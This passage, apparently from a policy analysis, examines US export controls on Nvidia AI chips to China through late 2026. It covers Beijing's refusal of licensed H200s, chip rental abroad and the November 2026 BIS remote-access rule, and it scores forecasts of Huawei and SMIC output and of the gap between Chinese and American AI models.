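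The same figures are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would cost about $16 billion at that price. Most of those chips may still belong to Nvidia or to distributors that Nvidia does not count as Chinese customers. The stockpile number comes from two anonymous sources, so it could also be too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Beijing's limits are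 an obvious possible reason for the halt. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop, because its newer chips were scarce and more profitable.

Kress's statement covered only the licensed Hopper chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than Nvidia has earned from all its Chinese customers in any year. The cards may not be delivered, though, because Beijing could block them as it blocked the H20.

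### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips throughout this period. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company barred from buying an advanced processor could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. The chip stays abroad, and the customer sends in its data and gets back a trained model or an answer. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. American officials have examined whether some of its chips were illegally diverted to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

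The January 2026 rule did little about this. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted chips for their own sites abroad, but a foreign company could buy the chips and rent them out. Nothing had replaced the AI Diffusion Rule either, which the administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. FDD writes that the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that the suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year.

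Renting chips abroad gives Chinese developers compute that the AEI scholars want to deny them, often from better chips than the H200. It also achieves part of what ITIF wanted from direct sales, because Nvidia gets paid and Chinese developers keep writing software for its chips. But chips rented in Malaysia take less business from Huawei if Beijing reserves work inside China for domestic chips.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies rent. Brookings, drawing on the analyst Paul Triolo, considers the reported evasion marginal and thinks domestic chips can meet China's commercial and military needs. According to Reuters, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Even $3 billion would roughly match all the licensed H200 sales, so the evasion does not look marginal, at least compared with what China was importing directly.

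### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS filed a rule against this trade on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says it wants to bring the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two main controls.

One licence requirement applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. A data centre that already supplies this much has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future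 export restrictions.

The other control lists Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as countries with a high risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to any of the five, whoever the final customer is. American companies operating there are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC make their chips.

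Like the Diffusion Rule, which it formally rescinds, the new rule is meant to control chips in countries that are not themselves targets. But it sets no national quotas and focuses mainly on Chinese customers. It singles out five countries instead of about 150 and drops the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so the controls also cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

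This design avoids some of ITIF's objections to the Diffusion Rule, because Poland and India no longer face a limit on their imports. The exemption for American operators also fits Fedasiuk's plan for American-run data centres abroad. Brookings had warned in June that extending controls to third countries to stop Chinese evasion would mostly isolate American companies. Singapore and Brazil may well resent being on the list, but as in 2025, they have few Chinese chips to turn to.

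The rule's success will depend partly on what sellers know. An operator that hides its customers may keep getting chips. Fedasiuk and Torres criticise the same weakness in the controls on chipmaking equipment. An operator could also try to spread Chinese customers across many small data centres. This would work better for answering users' questions than for training a large model, because training needs thousands of chips working together and linked sites count as one.

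AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the licence requirement exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, so read broadly, the exemption would cover two of the largest Chinese renters. Morrison Foerster calls it the "commercial recommender" exception, which suggests that it covers software that recommends videos and products, not the training of language models.

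Enforcement may be uneven because the Commerce Department will have to judge licence applications under a rule it did not write. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS announced this in its press release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end.

### Why Beijing refused most of the chips

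The sales that went through were too small and too recent to test ITIF's prediction, which depended on American chips being plentiful enough in China to take customers from Huawei. Beijing prevented that, most clearly by reserving inference for domestic chips. The 25 percent charge probably did not deter buyers, since by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server.

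The sales were a slightly better test of the AEI scholars' prediction. If 50,000 to 100,000 H200s reached the mainland, they added the equivalent of an eighth to a quarter of what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. They also went to training, where Chinese chips are weakest. But most arrived in the second half of the year, and no one has yet separated their effect on Chinese models from that of rented chips, smuggled chips and better software.

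Beijing's refusal is more informative than the sales, and there are at least three ways to interpret it. Brookings thinks China no longer needs American chips. It notes that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend, and that Huawei plans to raise performance by stacking chips, which would not require EUV machines. On this view, the controls have already ended the dependence that ITIF hoped to preserve.

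Chinese companies' behaviour counts against this. They paid triple for H200 servers, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards. Reuters also reports that Chinese alternatives do not yet match the H200's capabilities. DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows that a good Chinese model can run on Chinese chips, but it does not show that Chinese companies would choose those chips freely.

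A better explanation is that Beijing knows its companies need the chips and is willing to make them wait. If the Hong Kong figure is right, China is leaving the equivalent of about a year and a half of its own expected chip production outside its border. Brookings points to payment cards as a precedent. China accepted worse service for years by keeping Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market while China UnionPay built a competing network. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction only in 2024, and Visa was still waiting in 2026. Washington gave Beijing another reason to make its companies wait when it banned the H20 just as they were coming to rely on it.

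FDD likewise argues that Beijing is using limited purchases of the H200 to ease the strain on its leading companies while they move to domestic chips, and that it can stop buying at any time. If so, ITIF's plan to keep China "on the hook" fails even when some sales go through, because Beijing decides how many chips to admit and for what purpose.

In January, CNAS raised a third possibility, that the ambiguity may have helped Beijing bargain. Instructions from customs officials are easy to reverse, and Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in April. China had similarly used customs inspections to regulate fertiliser exports in 2021. This explanation has since become harder to defend. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major topic when the two leaders met in May, and Beijing relaxed its restrictions a little that summer without any visible American concession.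 Beijing could still be holding out for Blackwell chips, but Washington has not offered them. Greer's account also suggests that the administration did not seriously try ITIF's idea of negotiating for market access.

The record therefore best fits the explanation that Beijing accepted a large sacrifice for self-reliance. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because a Chinese company that could not import an H200 could often rent something better abroad. The November rule threatens that alternative, so refusing Nvidia's chips could hurt China much more after mid-February 2027. If Beijing then approves large imports, and Nvidia is willing to ship again, the arguments of ITIF and the AEI scholars will get something closer to a real test.

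## Forecasts of Chinese chip progress compared with the record

How long Beijing can keep refusing Nvidia's chips depends on how soon Chinese companies can make enough good ones themselves. ITIF and the AEI scholars have both made predictions specific enough to check. ITIF's first is in Ezell's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), and three more are in ITIF's May 2025 commentary. Miller made one in December 2025, and Fedasiuk and Torres made two in April 2026. Forecasts by the US Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis serve as outside benchmarks.

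A forecast that correctly predicts how many chips China makes can still be wrong about how good they are. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, so Huawei could ship more chips every year and still fall further behind Nvidia. Chip counts are also uncertain, and Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's volumes.

| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
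|---|---|---|
| Ezell for ITIF, August 2024: going it alone will be very difficult for China | SMIC still uses a 7 nm-class process, and Chinese companies are short of HBM | Held |
| ITIF, May 2025: Huawei's 910C and 910D will match the H100 at 60–70 percent of the cost | The 910C performs about 60 percent as well as the H100 | Failed |
| ITIF, May 2025: SMIC is close to making 5 nm chips | SMIC has a denser 7 nm process that falls short of 5 nm | Mixed |
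| ITIF, May 2025: controls will push buyers abroad towards Chinese chips | Few signs of it, but the rule that ITIF was criticising never took effect | Not yet testable |
| Commerce Department, June 2025: China will make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Huawei reportedly shipped about 800,000 | Failed |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025: a memory shortage will cut Huawei's output in 2026 | The shortage is severe, but Huawei expected much higher sales | Mixed |
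| Miller, December 2025: China's advanced chip capacity will be below 5 percent of the West's in 2026 and 2027 | Estimates for 2026 are all below 5 percent | Held for 2026; 2027 not yet testable |
| Fedasiuk and Torres, April 2026: China has enough machines for Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies in 2026 | Capacity looks sufficient, but no one has published a count of dies | Not yet testable |
| Fedasiuk and Torres, April 2026: production is growing faster than US officials expected | Shipments beat the official forecast, mostly with dies from TSMC | Mixed |

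### Huawei's shipments and SMIC's capacity

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, includes the official forecast of 200,000 chips. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought the official number was far too low and predicted 805,000 Ascends for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Fedasiuk and Torres cite reported shipments of 800,000, though their figure may come from the same research.

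Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on how many AI chips it sold. The company earned $7.5 billion from them in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, the average price would have been $37,500, well above the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly wanted for the much faster H200. At $27,000 each, Huawei would have needed to sell about 280,000. If it had sold 805,000, the average price would have been only about $9,300. Actual sales may lie in between, especially if Huawei kept some chips for its own cloud business. The official forecast was too low, but perhaps by less than a factor of four.

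The mistake made little difference to estimates of total compute. McGuire tested a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. He called this double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate that high. Even at that volume, Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia that year.

The higher shipments only partly support Fedasiuk and Torres's claim that older lithography machines sped up Chinese production, because most of the chips Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies from TSMC. Estimates of SMIC's contribution vary widely. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for almost 1.5 million Ascend chips, many of which Huawei could not finish for lack of memory. McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C chips. Officials clearly underestimated Huawei, but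 many of the chips it shipped beyond their forecasts used stockpiled dies.

SemiAnalysis's estimates of factory capacity, which do not depend on counting ASML's machines, are better evidence for the forecast that China can print 1.6 million dies in 2026. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If each wafer yields 12 good dies, a pessimistic assumption, Huawei needs about 11,000 wafers a month to meet its target, less than a fifth of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity.

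Other Chinese chip designers have more trouble getting wafers than Huawei does. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Huawei may well have enough dies while its smaller competitors wait for wafers.

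### The memory shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis calculated that China had acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung sent 7 million of those in the month between the announcement of the American memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

SemiAnalysis expected the foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory to run out around the end of 2025. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei's output would fall by more than half, even though Chinese factories could make enough logic dies for over 5 million 910Cs.

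The predicted shortage did occur. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, meets specifications. SK Hynix's yield is about 70 percent, so CXMT has to make two to four times as many chips to get the same number of good ones. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of 2026, although The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported that CXMT was already producing small quantities.

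A company would not normally start production with such a poor yield. Chinese chipmakers are so short of HBM that they buy it through unofficial channels at several times the usual price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent.

CXMT has meanwhile grown quickly in ordinary memory. Its share of world DRAM revenue reached 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 1 percent of the market in 2023. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still took nearly all HBM revenue. HBM requires stacking memory chips, a separate skill that CXMT has been slower to learn.

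The predicted fall in output is more doubtful. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders for its new Ascend 950PR. To reach that revenue with only 300,000 chips, it would have to sell them for an average of $40,000 each. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the related Ascend 950DT in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

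SemiAnalysis based its numbers on the 910C and assumed no smuggling. It also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed the 950 series around its own memory, including a slower type that is easier to obtain. Epoch AI still treats high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limit on Huawei's production, but counts stockpiled, smuggled and lower-bandwidth memory among Huawei's supplies.

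Revenue is an unreliable measure of how many chips are sold when prices are rising this fast. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. It also admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). SemiAnalysis was right about the shortage but probably wrong about how much it would reduce the number of chips. Total compute may have grown less than the number of chips, because the 950 series has less processing power per chip than the 910C.

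If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right that Huawei could have made 5 million chips without the memory controls, those controls have held the company back a great deal. In May 2025, ITIF listed them among the ways the policy had expanded too far.

### SMIC and the 5 nm process

In the same commentary, ITIF cited reports that SMIC was nearing the ability to make 5 nm chips. SMIC has since shipped Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, made with N+3, the third version of its 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), who took the chip apart for SemiAnalysis, found that its finest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nm, about 10 percent tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors. Interleaving two exposures on an immersion machine cannot make lines that repeat more closely than every 36 nm, so SMIC has to use more elaborate multi-patterning for its finest layers.

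Line spacing alone makes SMIC's N+3 process look more advanced than it is. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, notes that Intel's 18A process packs transistors much more densely and that N+3 cannot match the speed or efficiency of modern processes. N+3's density is close to that of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

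ITIF was right that SMIC was improving, but 19 months later nobody has found a 5 nm SMIC chip in a product teardown. The Kirin 9030 is a small phone chip, which is easier to make than a large AI die.

Ezell had been more cautious in 2024. He put SMIC about five years behind the leaders in advanced logic chips, and TSMC has been selling 5 nm chips since 2020, so the gap is still at least that wide. Beijing wanted China to meet 70 percent of its own chip needs by 2025, but Ezell expected it to reach 30 percent. He quoted Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who said Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Ezell's estimate that Chinese designers trailed by perhaps two years is harder to check, because a chip's performance depends on the factory as well as the design.

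Ezell said self-reliance would be very difficult "especially in the face of semiconductor export controls". Of ITIF's forecasts, this one has the best record, and it treated controls as an obstacle to China. Nine months later, ITIF argued that the controls were speeding up China's progress. The controls have helped SMIC commercially by leaving it a captive market. James reports that SMIC's revenue rose 36 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and its profit nearly tripled.

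### The Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

ITIF's forecast that Huawei's chips would match the H100 came from unnamed analysts. The 910C comes close to the H100 on paper, but DeepSeek researchers cited by McGuire put its actual performance at about 60 percent of the H100's. If it costs 60 to 70 percent as much, it provides no more computing power for the money than an H100, and possibly less. The roadmap Huawei published in September 2025 skipped the 910D, going from the 910C to the 950 series.

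Sources disagree about how the 950PR, which went on sale in early 2026, compares with Nvidia's H100. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that it still lagged the H100, while Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and the H200. But the H100 and H200 have the same processing power and differ mainly in memory, so a chip between them cannot calculate faster than the H100. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but that number relies on a low-precision format that the H20 does not support. Epoch AI's estimate that the Ascend 950 has about half the performance of the H100 fits Feith's ranking better than that of Tom's Hardware.

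ITIF made a similar mistake when it described the H20 as comparable to the H100. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. It is a reasonable substitute for running finished models but a poor one for training them, and the same can be true of a Chinese chip.

McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025. He expected it to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Huawei has since brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027. If Huawei meets that date, the gap will be narrower than McGuire expected for much of 2027. Huawei says each generation will double the power of the last. Since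 the 950 is weaker than the 910C, the 960 would have less than twice the 910C's power, which is far too little to catch up with Nvidia.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascends across twelve racks, but it uses nearly four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system. China has spare electricity, so this is less of a drawback there than in Virginia. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley thinks that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. But large systems use up scarce chips. McGuire calculated that even if production were very high, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

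### Total compute

Miller based his forecast on IFP's survey of published estimates. He referred to "sub-7nm" chips but presumably meant 7 nm and better, since SMIC offered nothing more advanced than 7 nm. The median estimates put China's capacity below 5 percent of the West's in both 2026 and 2027.

Feith's figure of 1 to 2 percent for 2026 comes from the same IFP analysis, so it does not independently confirm this. That analysis predicted that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while the United States would make 6.89 million.

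Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 is better support for Miller's claim, though it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers. CNAS covered all Chinese factories and expected them to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Even if a B300 counts as only two H200s, which understates the B300, that is less than 3 percent of IFP's figure for American production. All of these are estimates, and most were made before 2026 or early in the year. Miller would be wrong about 2026 only if Chinese output reached almost twice what CNAS expected.

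The forecast for 2027 will probably hold too. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone. In McGuire's high scenario, Huawei doubles its production to 4 million chips in 2027, but its compute falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. He calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output.

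Huawei executive Eric Xu said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report. That is believable because China has kept out most of the Nvidia chips that the US allows. It supports ITIF's claim that American companies have lost the Chinese market, although customers there cannot get as many chips as they want.

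### Chinese AI chips abroad

ITIF also argued in May 2025 that sweeping controls would push customers in other countries to Chinese suppliers. It was referring mainly to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped eight days later. Those customers could keep buying from Nvidia, so nobody knows whether they would have turned to Huawei.

In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Huawei has since been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, as The Straits Times reports, and leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. It also planned to offer its Ascend 950 cluster cloud service outside China from 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Foreign companies could then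 use Ascend chips without buying them.

Exporting Ascends would take chips away from DeepSeek and other Chinese customers who are waiting for them. Beijing might accept that for a few prominent projects, because a foreign government that builds its AI services on Ascends may keep buying them. China will not be able to export them in large numbers until it has more memory. In the meantime, the November 2026 rule on remote access could increase foreign demand for Ascends, since it makes Nvidia's chips harder to get in Malaysia and four other countries. If data centres in those countries still choose to wait for an American licence, ITIF's forecast will look much weaker.

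### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to the best American ones than Chinese chips are to Nvidia's. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

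Chinese companies do not depend on Chinese chips to train their best models, which explains most of the difference. DeepSeek and other leading developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running the finished models, according to The Straits Times. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips for its next model delayed training. Epoch AI adds that domestic chips are scattered among many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder.

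Some of the Nvidia chips are legal imports from earlier years, some are in rented data centres abroad, and others were smuggled. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the middle figure represents more computing power than all the Ascends that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

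Miller doubted that smuggling affected the strategic balance and may still be right about total compute, because 660,000 H100s are a small share of what American companies have. But they are plenty for training a few excellent models. Training a model takes a large cluster for some months, while serving hundreds of millions of users takes many more chips all the time. China can therefore be very short of compute overall while its best laboratories have enough for their most important projects.

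A three-month lag is a small handicap. According to McGuire, the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, it grows about 1.4 times in three months and 74 times in three years. If compute alone determined quality, a developer three months behind would need about 70 percent as much as the leader. A developer three years behind, as Huawei's chips are, would have little more than 1 percent.

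Chinese developers have found ways to use less compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from a company that hosts open AI models, suggests that a shortage of chips led to many of the innovations they have published. They have also learned directly from American models through distillation, which Feith says Chinese laboratories use on a large scale. Distillation works best for a follower, so it may explain how Chinese models stay close behind American ones without overtaking them.

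Raschka's figure of three months may also understate the whole gap. Benchmarks cover only part of what a model can do, and he compared publicly available models, while American companies also have stronger ones they have not released.

The small gap still weakens the AEI scholars' claim that chip controls will secure a lead in the best models, since four years of controls have not produced a long one. Supporters of denial can blame smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and the evidence for all three is good. But the benefit of further controls then depends on closing those routes, which Washington has so far done poorly. The argument about serving the world's users holds up better. Huawei has raised prices and has unfilled orders, as one would expect if Chinese companies had good models but too few chips to run them.

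ITIF can fairly say that the controls have not kept Chinese AI far behind. But the success of Chinese models is not evidence that Chinese chips have caught up, because most of those models were trained on Nvidia chips. Their success also does not strengthen ITIF's case for selling more chips to China. If DeepSeek and its competitors can come within three months of the American leaders while short of compute, they might close the rest of the gap with ample compute.
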